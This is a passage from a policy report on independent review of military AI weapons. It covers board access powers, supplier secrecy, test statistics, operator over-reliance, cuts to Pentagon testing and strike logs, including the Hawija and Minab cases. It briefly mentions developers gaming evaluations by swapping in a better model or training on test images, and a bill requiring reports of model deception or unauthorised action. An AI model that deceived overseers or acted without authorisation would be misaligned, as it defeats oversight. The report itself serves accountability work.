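The dispute was about the wording of the statute. The government accepted that NSIRA could see lawyers' advice in a review, because the section on reviews expressly allows it. The section on complaints refers only to "any privilege under the law of evidence", which the government argued was not explicit enough. A weapons statute should therefore name every kind of protected material the board may see, including legal advice and trade secrets.

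The statute should also settle what happens during a dispute over access. Three years of litigation would make a review of an AI model almost worthless, because the armed forces would probably have replaced the model by then. If a weapon could not enter service until the board had a complete file, delay would hurt the ministry more than the board. A purely advisory board would lack that leverage and would need a fast route to court. Access disputes also occur outside intelligence work, as the US board that oversees safety at military nuclear sites has had one.

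Even without litigation, NSIRA's pace would be too slow for weapons software. It notified Bill Blair of the review of online intelligence while he was defence minister, so no later than May 2025. The press reported the findings in November 2026.

A review board with access to a file may still be unable to publish its findings. In October 2025 Canada's defence department and armed forces went to court to stop NSIRA from publishing a report without further deletions. They argued that the passages would harm national defence or reveal legal advice, according to Unpublished's *Armed Forces, DND suing watchdog to block publication of critical report* (2025). Canada's Military Police Complaints Commission, which has a much narrower remit, also reported that disclosure problems limited its oversight in 2025.

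### Direct access in the Netherlands

The Dutch Review Committee on the Intelligence and Security Services (CTIVD) checks whether the country's civilian and military intelligence services obey the law. The Intelligence and Security Services Act 2017 requires both services to give the committee direct access to the data they process. Its staff can therefore search the services' systems without asking officials to select documents. The committee can also summon witnesses and experts and hear them under oath. Everyone involved in carrying out the act must cooperate, so a reviewer can question the technician who runs a system as well as the director.

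Despite its powers, CTIVD judges only whether the intelligence services act lawfully, whereas a weapons board would also need to judge whether a model works. CTIVD also has no general authority over the armed forces outside the military intelligence service. In 2020 an army unit, the Land Information Manoeuvre Centre, collected online information about people in the Netherlands during the pandemic. Because the unit was not part of that service, others investigated it.

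The same gap could appear with AI. CTIVD could examine a target-recognition model used by the military intelligence service, but probably not the same model if an artillery brigade used it. A weapons statute should define the board's access by the system under review, whichever part of the armed forces uses it.

Log-in rights are also of little help if an agency keeps poor records. CTIVD reported in December 2018 that the two services had not yet built adequate internal controls for parts of their data processing under the new act. A weapons board could face the same problem if developers did not record where their training images came from. The law would have to require the ministry and its suppliers to create these records.

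### Information that only a company holds

Toh and Ayoub warn that proprietary AI could turn Deeks's "double black box" into a triple one, because suppliers add secrets of their own. Voluntary disclosure has a poor record. In 2021 the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial technology for the armed forces, began asking suppliers to fill in worksheets on how they tested their models and protected them from manipulation. Its review a year later found that suppliers tended to leave out sensitive information and even basic details of how their algorithms worked. The Pentagon also lacked the staff and tools to check the answers.

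The military can have trouble even with systems it already uses. In September 2025, an Army memo found "critical deficiencies" in a battlefield communications system developed by contractors including Palantir and Anduril. According to the memo, the Army could not control what users saw or did because the system was a "black box". The Army says it dealt with the problems immediately, but an independent reviewer who examined the system earlier might have found them first.

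A department may not have a copy of the model. The model's weights, the numbers learned in training that determine its answers, may stay on the supplier's computers while the military sends questions and receives answers. A right of access like NSIRA's, which applies to information that a department possesses or controls, might not cover the weights.

A contract could extend that right to records held by a supplier. In a 2011 freedom of information case, the Supreme Court of Canada held that a document outside a department's possession can still be under its control if a senior official could reasonably expect to obtain a copy on request. If courts read NSIRA's statute the same way, a clause entitling the defence department to a supplier's test records could also give NSIRA access to them. This argument rests on an analogy, though, and a new statute could give the board the right directly.

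American buying practices make such clauses harder to obtain. Toh and Ayoub report that the Pentagon has bought licences for Maven as a commercial product. Defence purchasing rules have generally stopped officials from demanding technical information that sellers of commercial software do not normally give customers. The department also favours flexible prototype agreements that let contractors keep more of their intellectual property. Toh and Ayoub want it to negotiate the data rights it needs for audits. It should do so before signing, while suppliers are still competing for the work. The Pentagon let Lockheed Martin take charge of maintaining the F-35 fighter early in the programme, and has since struggled to oversee repairs and control their cost.

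An audit clause for an AI weapon should give audit rights to the board as well as the department, so that a department friendly to the supplier cannot waive the board's right. It should require the supplier to keep old versions of the model, announce changes before making them and report any serious flaw it discovers in a related civilian product. The same duties must apply to subcontractors. For example, xAI's Grok runs inside Palantir's Maven, so a right to audit only Palantir would not cover xAI's training records.

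### Models whose makers cannot see their use

General-purpose models create a different problem, because a company that provides a language model for a classified network normally cannot see what users type or how the model replies. In Maven's case, xAI should know how it trained Grok, and Palantir should know how its software passes information to the model, but only the military knows what operators asked and what they did with the answers.

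A company could therefore promise that its model was safe for one purpose without knowing that the military was using it for another. It also could not check whether users obeyed the limits in its contract. A board with access to both sides' records could compare the developer's list of known failures with how the military used the model. For instance, if the developer knew that the model misread coordinates in long documents, the board could find out whether targeting staff were giving it long documents that contained coordinates.

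### What companies want

Palantir told the Lords committee that nobody can assess an AI capability properly "in isolation" from the sensors, software and people around it. This is a good argument for broad access, because a reviewer who saw only the model would miss a confusing screen or a sensor that fed it poor images. The company also offered the committee live demonstrations of its products. A demonstration can teach legislators a lot about how the software works, but the seller chooses the scenario and has usually rehearsed it, so a board would need to repeat it with its own data.

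Toh and Ayoub report that other industry leaders have urged the Pentagon to let "more mature vendors" certify their own software. American regulators gave Boeing a similar role in approving its own aircraft, and experts believe that this contributed to the design flaws behind two fatal crashes. Still, an experienced company may well test its products better than an understaffed ministry could, so its results could be valuable evidence if the board were free to repeat the tests.

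Suppliers also have legitimate secrets, such as a model's weights, which a rival could use to copy years of expensive work. This is a reason to control how the board handles the material, but not to refuse inspection. US law already makes it a crime for federal employees to disclose trade secrets without authority.

### Inspection without leaks

A board's archive would be a valuable target for spies. An enemy who learned that a recognition model failed in snow could time operations for snowy weather, and a complete set of files would reveal such weaknesses across the whole arsenal.

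Reviewers can reduce the risk by reading the most sensitive material in secure rooms, without phones or any means of copying files. The ministry already has such rooms, but if the board used them, the ministry could see who visited and perhaps which files they opened. The board would be better off with its own premises, though these take time to build. NSIRA's secretariat, for example, worked on its new high-security offices between 2021 and 2024.

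The board could also divide its staff into teams and give reviewers access only to the projects they need to examine. A careless or disloyal employee could then expose only part of the archive. But separate teams might not notice that two weapons share a faulty component, so a few senior engineers would need access to all the projects.

Reviewers can test a model without taking its weights off site. They would bring their own test images to the company or military base, run the model there on a computer with no outside connection, and leave with only the scores. They would then wipe the images from the machine, because a developer who kept them could train the next version to pass. Simmons-Edler and colleagues propose a similar division of work for international standards, in which countries would agree on common requirements and each government would test its own weapons with its own personnel.

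The reviewers would also have to check that the company had not given them a better model than the one in the field. They could do this with little effort using a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from a file, because changing even one of the model's weights would produce a different hash. The board could record the hash during the test and later compare it with the deployed model's hash. It would need to record and compare the threshold and other settings too, since an identical model with a lower threshold would behave differently.

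A model could perform well on thousands of images in on-site testing and still contain a fault that only a rare input would trigger. For the most dangerous systems, the board should therefore have the right to examine the weights and training data under supervision on the supplier's premises.

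## How a technical review tests an AI weapon

A board learns from a complete review file what the developer and the armed forces believe about a weapon, and then has to test whether those beliefs are correct.

Suppose a defence ministry submits a loitering munition that circles at 1,500 metres for up to half an hour to search for mobile missile launchers. An image classifier, a model that sorts pictures into categories, scores every vehicle in the camera's view. If the score passes a threshold, an operator has 20 seconds to approve or reject an attack. The ministry also wants the munition to attack without approval when jamming cuts its link to the operator. This munition and its results are invented, but the arithmetic applies to real classifiers.

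### Defining the task and the errors

The claim that a munition "recognises missile launchers" is too vague to test. A testable claim would be that it finds two named types of launcher in daylight, from 1,500 metres, when at least half of the vehicle is visible. The board should also set the pass marks before anyone sees a result, because afterwards it would come under pressure to accept whatever the munition scored.

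The board needs to count misses and false alarms separately. A miss, where the classifier fails to flag a launcher, leaves an enemy weapon in action. A false alarm, where it flags another vehicle as a launcher, could lead to a strike on a bus. A single accuracy score does not distinguish between them. On a road with one launcher and 99 lorries, a classifier that never flagged anything would be 99 percent accurate despite missing the launcher.

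An attack can be unlawful even if the classifier identifies the target correctly. The classifier cannot detect whether the launcher's crew is surrendering or whether the launcher is parked beside an occupied school. In the supervised mode, the operator might notice, but nobody can once jamming has cut the link. The board would therefore have to ask what commanders must know about an area before they launch the weapon.

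### Choosing the test conditions

Three types of terrain, three types of weather, two times of day and two levels of traffic make 36 combinations. The board could not test all of them equally, so it would concentrate on the places where the armed forces expect to use the munition and on the conditions most likely to make it fail. Simmons-Edler and colleagues give the example of a model that was trained in forests and misidentifies vehicles in the desert.

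The tests also need many vehicles that look like launchers, such as fuel tankers, mobile cranes and fire engines. Almost any classifier would seem safe on an empty test range because there is nothing to hit by mistake. A useful model is Senator Adam Schiff's HALO Act, which, according to Just Security, would require tests in operational environments with a realistic civilian presence.

The early Maven scores, such as 30 percent in snow, date from 2024 or before and are usually quoted without the sample sizes needed to judge their precision. If 30 percent meant three tanks out of ten, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 7 to 65 percent, whereas 300 out of 1,000 would narrow the range to about 27 to 33 percent. Armed forces seldom publish comparable results for the systems they use today, so a board would have to produce its own.

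### How many clean trials are enough

Suppose the board wants to show that the munition flags fewer than one in 100 of the civilian vehicles it encounters. If the true false-alarm rate is p, the chance of no false alarms in n independent trials is (1 − p)^n. Setting that chance to 5 percent and solving for p gives 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n. Statisticians call this the 95 percent upper bound, because if the true rate were any higher, n trials would produce no false alarms less than one time in 20.

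| Independent trials without an error | Upper bound on the error rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

Ten perfect demonstrations, which might impress a visiting minister, are therefore compatible with an error rate of one in four.

The 299-trial test can easily fail a weapon that meets the limit. A munition with a true false-alarm rate of 0.5 percent, half the permitted rate, would complete it without error only about 22 percent of the time. The board could instead allow one error in 473 trials, which supports the same 1 percent limit.

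Repeated attempts make the test too easy to pass. A munition with a true rate of exactly 1 percent has about a 5 percent chance of passing by luck. If a developer submits ten such versions, the chance that at least one passes is about 40 percent. The board therefore needs to record failed attempts and demand stronger evidence from developers who repeatedly resubmit.

All these figures assume that the trials are independent, but real trials rarely are. Thirty flights could yield 3,000 pictures of vehicles, but pictures from one flight share the same light and camera, and often show the same vehicle. A standard correction divides the number of pictures by 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the number of pictures per flight and r measures how closely their results agree, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely). With 100 pictures per flight and r at 0.5, the 3,000 pictures count as about 59 independent trials.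 The board could then rule out an error rate above 5 percent, whereas treating every picture as an independent trial would have put the limit at 0.1 percent.

More flights on different days and over different vehicles would help more than extra pictures from the same flights. Simulation is cheaper and can produce thousands of scenes, but the scenes all share the simulator's mistakes, so if it renders snow incorrectly, every snowy trial has the same error.

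### When real targets are rare

Suppose the classifier finds 90 percent of launchers and wrongly flags 2 percent of other vehicles. The developer tests it on 500 pictures of launchers and 500 of other vehicles. It flags 450 launchers and 10 other vehicles, so about 98 percent of its alerts are right.

Launchers are much rarer in the field. If 100 of 10,000 objects are valid targets, the same classifier gives 90 correct alerts and 198 false ones (2 percent of the other 9,900), so fewer than a third of its alerts are correct. A reviewer who saw only the developer's 98 percent figure would badly misjudge the weapon.

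For only about one in ten alerts to be false, the classifier would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.1 percent, or 10 of the 9,900 other objects. Showing that rate takes 2,995 independent trials without a false alarm. A munition meant for busy areas therefore needs a better classifier and a much larger test, which the ministry may not be able to afford. If the ministry cannot afford it, the board should restrict where the munition may be used rather than accept weaker evidence.

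### Testing the operator with the machine

In the supervised mode, all 288 alerts go to an operator. Suppose the operator approves 95 percent of the correct alerts and rejects 90 percent of the false ones. The force then attacks about 86 launchers and 20 objects that are not launchers. If the operator rejects only half of the false alerts, the force attacks 99 objects that are not launchers.

Reviewers could measure the rejection rate by having trained operators use the real screen to judge a mix of correct alerts and known false ones. The alerts have to arrive at a realistic pace. At 20 seconds each, 288 alerts would take 96 minutes of unbroken concentration, and an operator who is careful in the first ten minutes may approve nearly everything by the end.

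Experiments suggest that people defer to a machine's advice quite easily. Colin Holbrook and colleagues at the University of California, Merced, published two in *Scientific Reports* in 2024. Participants playing drone operators briefly saw pictures of enemies and civilians, decided whether to fire, and then received a robot's opinion, which was random. When the robot disagreed, they changed their minds more than half of the time. Their accuracy fell from about 70 percent for first choices to about 50 percent for final ones.

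In a 2024 study, Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft with and without advice. People who knew a little about AI were the most likely to rely on it too much. Those who knew nothing about it were slightly averse to it, and those who knew more were better balanced. A short training course might therefore make operators trust AI more without improving their judgement.

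Neither study tested trained military crews, so a board could not apply the percentages directly to them. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation goes further in *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), asserting that human supervision "collapses under realistic operational conditions". A board could test this prediction, and the result probably depends on the screen, the workload and the time allowed. Just Security points out that the bills in Congress do not settle how much time and information operators need for their involvement to work as a safeguard. The WARP Act, from senators Mark Kelly and Tom Cotton, would at least require the Pentagon to study how AI affects its people's skills and performance.

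Software that writes plans is harder to check than software that detects vehicles. In September 2025, Major General Robert Claude described a US Air Force experiment in which AI tools produced ten courses of action in about ten seconds, while human planners took about 16 minutes to produce three. But not all of the AI's plans were viable, and some mistakes were subtle, such as choosing the wrong sensor for the weather. A planner who received ten plausible plans could easily miss such a mistake.

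Language models need a further test because the same question can produce different answers. Reviewers could ask a model to summarise the evidence about a building 50 times, with small changes in wording, and check each claim against the original documents. They would count invented facts and important omissions, such as a recent report that the building had become a clinic. A model that got 49 summaries right would have a high average score, but an analyst who asked only once could still get the wrong one.

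### Testing against deception

In *Four Battlegrounds* (2023), the defence analyst Paul Scharre describes a trial by the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA. Engineers spent six days teaching a robot to detect approaching marines. Eight marines then tried to reach it undetected, and all succeeded. Two somersaulted across the field, two hid under a cardboard box, and one disguised himself as a fir tree.

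An ordinary trial would not have revealed this, because marines normally walk. For the munition, the board would give a separate team launchers, netting, paint and a modest budget, and ask it to fool the classifier. The team should try to cause false alarms as well as misses. If the classifier classifies a painted drainpipe on a bus roof as a missile tube, an enemy could provoke an attack on civilians and then publicise it.

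The board should report which tricks worked against the weapon, how much they cost and whether operators noticed them, rather than a simple failure rate. The 299-trial rule is valid only if test cases resemble the cases the weapon will meet later, but an enemy who finds a trick that works will use it every time.

### Setting limits and deciding when to test again

Suppose tests indicate that the classifier's false-alarm rate is below 0.1 percent in open desert but rises to 2 percent in towns, and that it misses most launchers in snow. The board could approve attacks without an operator in the desert, require an operator's approval in towns, and prohibit use in snow.

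Even the desert approval carries some risk. If the munition encounters 50 other vehicles on each flight, a false-alarm rate of 0.1 percent means an average of one false alarm every 20 flights. The true rate may be lower, since 0.1 percent is an upper bound, but a campaign of 100 flights could still hit five vehicles by mistake. To decide whether that is acceptable, the board would also have to consider who is likely to be in those vehicles and what other weapon the force would use instead.

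The approval should name its re-review triggers, the changes that end it, and state which tests each one requires.

| Change | What the reviewers repeat |
|---|---|
| Retrained or replaced model | All classifier tests |
| Lower confidence threshold | False-alarm and operator tests |
| New camera or flying height | Classifier tests with new pictures |
| New type of target | The full review, starting with the definition of the task |
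| Different terrain or much heavier traffic | Tests in the new conditions |
| New decoys or camouflage | Deception tests |
| More false alarms in use than in testing | Whichever tests failed to predict them |

A model update makes much of the earlier evidence obsolete, including the 2,995 clean trials, which tested the old model. If engineers retrain the model to recognise a third type of launcher, it might also begin to flag cranes. Evidence about the engine and warhead still holds if nobody has altered them. Reviewers can run the new model overnight on stored pictures that the developer has never seen. Repeating the flights costs more, but it is the only way to find out how the new model behaves with a shaking camera and a tired operator.

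A narrow definition of "change" could exempt such updates from re-review. Representative Valerie Foushee's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026), a proposal for the House defence bill, would order a review of the risks of advanced AI and a reassessment of certain decisions at least every two years. Its definition of a material enhancement excludes "routine fine-tuning on additional data" that does not materially alter what a system can do. That definition makes sense for the amendment's proposed ban on AI that improves itself without permission, but it would be a poor trigger for re-reviewing a classifier, because fine-tuning could raise the false-alarm rate to an unacceptable level without adding any capability.

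### Should an AI weapon be as good as a person?

Senator Elissa Slotkin's *AI Guardrails Act of 2026* would prohibit autonomous weapons from using lethal force without appropriate levels of human judgment and supervision. In extraordinary circumstances, the defence secretary could waive the ban for up to a year at a time. The secretary would first have to certify that the system's probability of error did not exceed "the documented error rate of trained human operators" doing equivalent work in equivalent conditions. Weapons that operate with appropriate human judgment and supervision would not have to meet this standard.

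The comparison with human operators has some appeal, because a board that demanded perfection from machines could keep a worse human system in use. The standard would also require the armed forces to measure how often their own operators are wrong, which would be useful in itself.

A fair test would show the same scenes to the munition and to trained operators, with the same sensors and time limits, and use launchers and other vehicles whose identity the testers knew. Early Maven would clearly have failed such a test on tanks, since it got 40 percent wrong and the analysts got 16 percent wrong. When the error rates are closer, testers need large samples to tell them apart. If operators made 20 errors in 1,000 scenes and the munition made 15, chance could easily explain the difference.

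The bill's larger problem is that it combines different kinds of error in one probability. Suppose the operators' 20 errors were 18 missed launchers and two attacks on civilian vehicles, while the munition's 15 errors were five missed launchers and 10 attacks on civilian vehicles. The munition would meet the standard even though it attacked five times as many civilian vehicles as the operators did. A board should compare each kind of error separately.

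Software with the same error rate as people can still cause more harm if it works faster. If both are wrong in 1 percent of attacks, 100 attacks by people would produce one mistake on average, and 1,000 attacks by software would produce ten. Every copy of the software can also repeat the same mistake, whereas a second human operator may notice what the first one missed. The board would need to set a limit on expected harm for the whole operation as well as compare the software with people.

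Slotkin's bill has two further problems. It counts results "inconsistent with commander intent" as errors, so if a commander ordered a strike on the wrong building and the system hit it accurately, that might not count as an error. The bill also allows waivers at the start of formal development, but it requires the notice to Congress to include results from realistic operational tests, which cannot exist for a weapon that has not been built yet.

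Just Security reports that the Senate's version of the 2027 defence bill kept Slotkin's prohibition but dropped the waiver. That made the rule on autonomous weapons stricter, but it also removed the only situation in which the department would have had to meet her error-rate standard.

### The Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation

Congress has required independent oversight of weapons testing since 1983, when it created the Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation. The Senate supported the move by 91 votes to 5. According to a letter published in August by the Office of Senator Warren (2026), Congress created the position in response to scandals such as the M16 rifle's malfunctions in Vietnam and the test failures of the Sergeant York anti-aircraft gun.

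The military services carry out most of the tests, and the director oversees them. According to PolicyRisk's summary of the statute, the director's main powers are to access the services' records and data, send observers to tests, and communicate directly with the defence secretary without anyone else's approval. A major weapon generally cannot go into full production until the director has reported on whether the tests were adequate and the weapon worked. The department can still buy a weapon after a bad report, but Congress will have the criticism on record.

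These powers are a good starting point for an AI weapons board. For instance, the director could insist on testing the munition in snow and tell Congress if the service refused. But the office focuses on large programmes shortly before full production, and the statute allows it only to advise on developmental testing. This arrangement is less suitable for a model that engineers retrain every month than for a tank.

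The office was also easy to shrink. On 27 May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered it to eliminate functions that he considered redundant or that no statute required. *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), lists 89 authorised civilian posts in May 2025, 30 in June and 45 by January 2026. Warren's letter, which also cites GAO, gives the starting figure as 126. The number of weapons programmes on the office's oversight list fell from 265 in 2024 to 173 in 2025.

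Staff told GAO that they had to take on more programmes, some in fields they did not know. They also lost access to test data for about two months, because the order stopped work on a contract with the research centre that managed the data. GAO found that the office now had less capacity to oversee tests. This makes it more likely that nobody will record a weapon's faults before troops receive it, though it does not prove that any particular weapon is unsafe.

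The loss of capacity may affect AI weapons more than most other weapons, because many are likely to be bought through faster procurement routes. Staff were concerned that the services could use one such route, the "middle tier of acquisition", to avoid some operational tests. In February 2026 the office was overseeing only 15 of roughly 110 projects on that route, according to the Office of Senator Warren.

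In his memo, Hegseth presented the cuts as a way to save more than $300 million a year. *Behemoth Golden Dome may face lackluster scrutiny in Trump's Pentagon* (Albon, 2025) cites anonymous sources who said that the office's plan to oversee tests of Golden Dome, the president's missile-defence project, had helped to trigger them. These accounts cannot settle why the cuts were made, but any tester who can embarrass a favoured project risks similar cuts.

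Congress repeatedly objected to the cuts. In June 2025, the House Appropriations Committee asked Hegseth to explain them, and a month later the Senate Armed Services Committee ordered the GAO review, as Bertuca (2025) reported in *Senate defense committee seeks review of Hegseth's cuts to independent weapons testers*. For 2026, negotiators from both chambers provided $336 million for operational testing, about $18 million more than the White House had requested, ArcaMax reported. The 2026 defence act also required the secretary to request enough money each year for the director to carry out the office's legal duties.

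The Pentagon's budget tables, *RDT&E Programs (R-1)* (2026), show that the next request would cut funding for operational testing by two-thirds, to $112.4 million in 2027. A duty to request "sufficient" money evidently did little to restrain a secretary who wanted a smaller office. A statute for a review board would do better to set a minimum number of technical staff and let the board send its own budget estimate directly to Congress.

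On 30 July 2026, the office also removed the links to 25 years of annual reports from its website. The department called this "a proactive measure" to strengthen operational security, according to the Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group. POGO (2026) argues that the removal appears to break the law, which requires an unclassified annual report and public access to reports of this kind. The security argument is weak because the documents had been public for years, and the files were still on the website in mid-August for anyone who knew the addresses.

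Warren and Representative Donald Norcross demanded that the department restore the reports and reverse the cuts. The compromise defence bill of 8 December has sections on the reports and on deputy directors, whose senior posts the reorganisation had eliminated. It also has a section on a repository for test data, which GAO had suggested so that the office would not have to depend on a contractor's repository. The budget was still unsettled on 8 December. Representative Tom Cole's *Amendment to the Senate Amendment to H.R. 1520* (2026) proposed that day to extend temporary government funding until 19 March 2027. Such funding generally continues at the previous year's level, so the proposal would probably postpone the cut to testing without ruling it out.

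## Records and investigations after an operation

A review board needs post-operation data to reconstruct a strike, and witnesses who can explain what is missing from the data. Both are hard to get. A Dutch commission did not report on a 2015 air strike in Hawija, Iraq, until 2025, and by late October 2026 the Pentagon had not published its findings on the February strike on a school in Minab, Iran.

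### What a log should contain

Suppose a targeting program proposes a building, an officer approves it and a missile destroys it. The next day, local people report that it was a clinic. An outsider trying to find out what went wrong would need these records:

| Record | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|
| Sensor input | Whether ambulances or a clinic sign were visible |
| Intelligence files used, with their dates | Whether the building's entry was out of date |
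| Model version and settings | Which software to rerun on the same input |
| Output and confidence score | What the software called the building, and how sure it was |
| The operator's screen | Whether the officer could see a warning |
| The operator's actions | Whether the officer opened the source image or only pressed "approve" |
| Time taken | Whether there was time for a real check |
| Authorisation | Who approved the strike, and under what limits |
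| Damage assessment | What the missile hit and who was reportedly hurt |

The dates of the intelligence files used in an operation matter to an investigation because software can work as designed and still repeat an error entered in a database years earlier. These dates are easy to leave out of the record because they are not part of the model.

The log should include rejected proposals too. If an officer approved this building after rejecting 60 of the previous 200 proposals, the approval probably involved some thought, whereas an officer who had approved all 200 may have stopped checking.

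Because a language model's answers vary, investigators would also want the exact question, the documents the model retrieved and the whole reply.

A loitering munition destroys its recorder when it attacks. It can transmit its data beforehand, but not if jamming has cut the link, which is when it might attack without an operator's approval. Before fielding such a weapon, the ministry should therefore have to explain which records would survive. If almost none would, the board has a good reason to restrict attacks without a link.

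### Keeping the log and detecting changes

Limited storage is a weak reason to delete records. An hour of high-definition video at five megabits per second takes up about 2.25 gigabytes. Keeping an hour for each of the 13,000 targets that the White House counted in the Iran war would take about 29 terabytes, which fits on a few ordinary hard drives. Raw data from large sensors would need much more space, but the force could keep only the part that the model analysed.

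The armed forces have to create the log because they run the system, but they should not be the only ones able to confirm that it is authentic. The board could hold only a cryptographic fingerprint of the log, to limit what spies could steal from the board, and take a full copy of the relevant part when someone reports civilian harm.

The fingerprint would come from a chain of hashes, short codes that change whenever a file changes. Each new entry in the log includes the hash of the entry before it. If someone later alters the confidence score in entry 500, its hash no longer matches the one stored in entry 501. A forger could recalculate entry 501 and everything after it, so the system should send its latest hash to the board every hour. The forged chain would then not match the hashes the board already held.

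This method detects changes to an entry, but not an entry that was false from the start or an event that nobody logged. To find those, the board would have to compare the log with other records, such as counts of missiles fired.

Records should be kept until any inquiry that may need them has finished. The Dutch public learned of its air force's role in Hawija more than four years after the strike, and the official inquiry took another five years. A five-year retention limit would have let the ministry delete the evidence before the inquiry was half finished. A statute could set a minimum retention period of perhaps ten years and forbid any deletion while a complaint or investigation is open.

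### What the 2026 bills would require

Senator Schiff's HALO Act would require weapons to keep records of target selection data, "decision logic" and operators' actions, in enough detail for a later review of compliance. Since nobody can read a neural network's reasoning, the sensible interpretation of "decision logic" is that the department must keep the model itself, though the bill does not specify for how long.

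The bill's exemptions also apply to this duty, so the department could argue that it need not keep these records for Maven. A separate duty to send Congress after-action reports is broader, because it covers significant uses of any AI in the department. Those reports must include details of incidents with civilian casualties.

Senator Gillibrand's Secure and Accountable Military AI Act would require companies that supply the most capable general-purpose models to report within 72 hours any stolen model weights, foreign attempts to gain access, compromised supply chain or tampered training data. They would have seven days to report serious vulnerabilities and worrying behaviour by a model, such as deception or unauthorised action.

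Those deadlines would be useful for security, but a strike on the wrong building would not normally count as an incident. They also run only from when the company discovers the problem, and a company that cannot see how the military uses its model may never discover it.

The Senate committee's version of the 2027 defence bill would create a repository for records of failures of autonomous weapons and military AI. The House version would set up a reporting programme for AI incidents and vulnerabilities. Neither version had become law by 8 December.

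| Proposal | What leads to a record or report | Who receives it | Would it cover a strike on a clinic? |
|---|---|---|---|
| HALO Act, records | Use of a covered weapon | The department keeps it | Yes, unless the system is exempt |
| HALO Act, after-action reports | Significant use of AI | Congressional committees | Yes |
| Gillibrand bill, contractor reports | Security incident or worrying model behaviour | Under secretary for research and engineering | Usually not |
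| Senate committee's repository | Failure of a weapon or AI system | The department | Only if someone classes it as a failure |

A rule that requires reports only of a "failure" could leave many incidents unreported. If software accurately repeats an outdated record, its users may see nothing wrong with the software and report nothing. A better rule would require a report whenever an AI system contributed to a strike that reportedly harmed civilians, and leave investigators to determine the cause.

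A board outside the department would not automatically see any of this material, so its statute would have to give it direct access to the repository and a copy of each contractor's report when the department receives it. Just Security's comparison of the Senate bills also finds that none of them deals with investigations after a strike in which AI contributed to civilian harm.

### The Dutch commission on Hawija

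On the night of 2 June 2015, Dutch F-16s bombed an Islamic State factory for vehicle bombs in Hawija. The explosives inside set off a much larger blast, which wrecked the surrounding neighbourhood and killed at least 70 people. Later research by the Dutch peace organisation PAX, Utrecht University and the Iraqi group Al-Ghad put the number of civilian dead at 85 or more. The Dutch government did not disclose its part in the strike until the broadcaster NOS and the newspaper NRC revealed it in October 2019.

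The defence ministry then set up an independent commission under Winnie Sorgdrager, a former justice minister, to find out how the strike had led to civilian deaths and what the ministry should learn from it. Criminal guilt was outside the commission's mandate. The commission could read the ministry's classified files and interview ministry staff, but unlike a parliamentary inquiry it could not compel anyone to testify.

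The commission never obtained the full American intelligence on the target, a serious gap because the Dutch had relied on that intelligence when they agreed to the strike. The ministry also failed to produce video of the attack, then found some later in 2025, after the commission had reported.

The commission concluded that the Netherlands had depended too heavily on its American partner and could do too little to check what it was told. It also found that the ministry should have realised that civilians lived near the factory.

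The commission also judged that parliament had received incorrect and incomplete information. In June 2015 the defence minister, Jeanine Hennis-Plasschaert, told members that as far as she knew Dutch strikes had caused no civilian casualties. The ministry had by then received American reports that civilians had probably died in Hawija.

AI had no known role in Hawija, but allies that share targeting software could easily repeat the problem. NATO bought a version of Maven in 2025. If one country's software proposes a target and another country's pilot bombs it, the pilot's government may hold only the last part of the log. A statute could bar the armed forces from accepting such a target unless the partner agrees to preserve the rest of the log and show it to the board.

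### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, two cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab. A UN fact-finding mission reported 157 deaths, 123 of them children, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Airwars (2026), which monitors civilian casualties, counts at least 157 dead and at least 95 wounded. Iranian state media gave a total of 182.

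The public evidence that the missiles were American is strong. President Trump blamed Iran on 7 March without offering evidence. The next day, the research group Bellingcat authenticated a video of a Tomahawk missile striking beside the school, and ProPublica noted that the United States was the only party to the war known to have Tomahawks. The military's preliminary assessment found the United States at fault, an unnamed official said in an NPR report on Michigan Public (2026). In September the military had still not officially accepted responsibility, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026).

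The most detailed explanation of the strike comes from a Bloomberg investigation, which relied on people involved in the Pentagon's unpublished inquiry. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) summarises the investigation, but its headline goes well beyond the reporting. The school stood on land that was once part of a military compound. By 2017, walls and separate entrances appear to have separated it from the neighbouring base, and a 2018 satellite image showed a football pitch and playground markings. An analyst noticed the changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main intelligence database, which still listed the site as military.

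The UN mission reached a harsher conclusion. It rejected the possibility that the missiles had hit the school by accident during an attack on the base, as Anzalone (2026) reported in *UN Report*, and found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. That finding may still be compatible with Bloomberg's account, since planners can deliberately aim at a building while wrongly believing it to be military. The American targeting records would be the best evidence of whether they did enough to check. The mission cannot bring criminal cases (CNA, *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*, 2026), and "reasonable grounds" is a lower standard than proof at a trial.

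Nobody has publicly shown that an AI error caused the strike. Bloomberg's sources said Maven had included the school among its recommended targets for the first day, and that some staff at US Central Command trusted its recommendations too much. If they are right, the software helped to put an old human error on the target list, and people then approved the strike. David Petraeus, a retired general, said in October that he believed a person had made the final decision. The New York Times (2026) reported in March that investigators were examining whether AI models or other data programs were to blame. It added that Anthropic's Claude worked with Maven to identify points of interest but did not directly create targets.

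The reports also differ on whether anyone received a warning. Bloomberg's sources said that some staff had expected Maven to flag the outdated intelligence, but it did not. CNN's sources said that the Pentagon's target-development platform had carried repeated alerts to recheck old intelligence, which staff ignored for "expediency", according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*. Both accounts could be true if the alerts concerned only the age of the file, or came from a different program. A board would need to know whether staff ignored alerts, which would call for changes in training and command, or never received them, which would call for changes to the software. A recording of the operators' screens could probably show which happened.

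Palantir told Bloomberg that it was not responsible for the underlying data and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. After the strike, it added a function to Maven that rechecks the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies. This does not prove that the earlier version was defective, but the military needs to preserve the version it used in February, because an investigator who tested only the current version might find that it catches the mistake.

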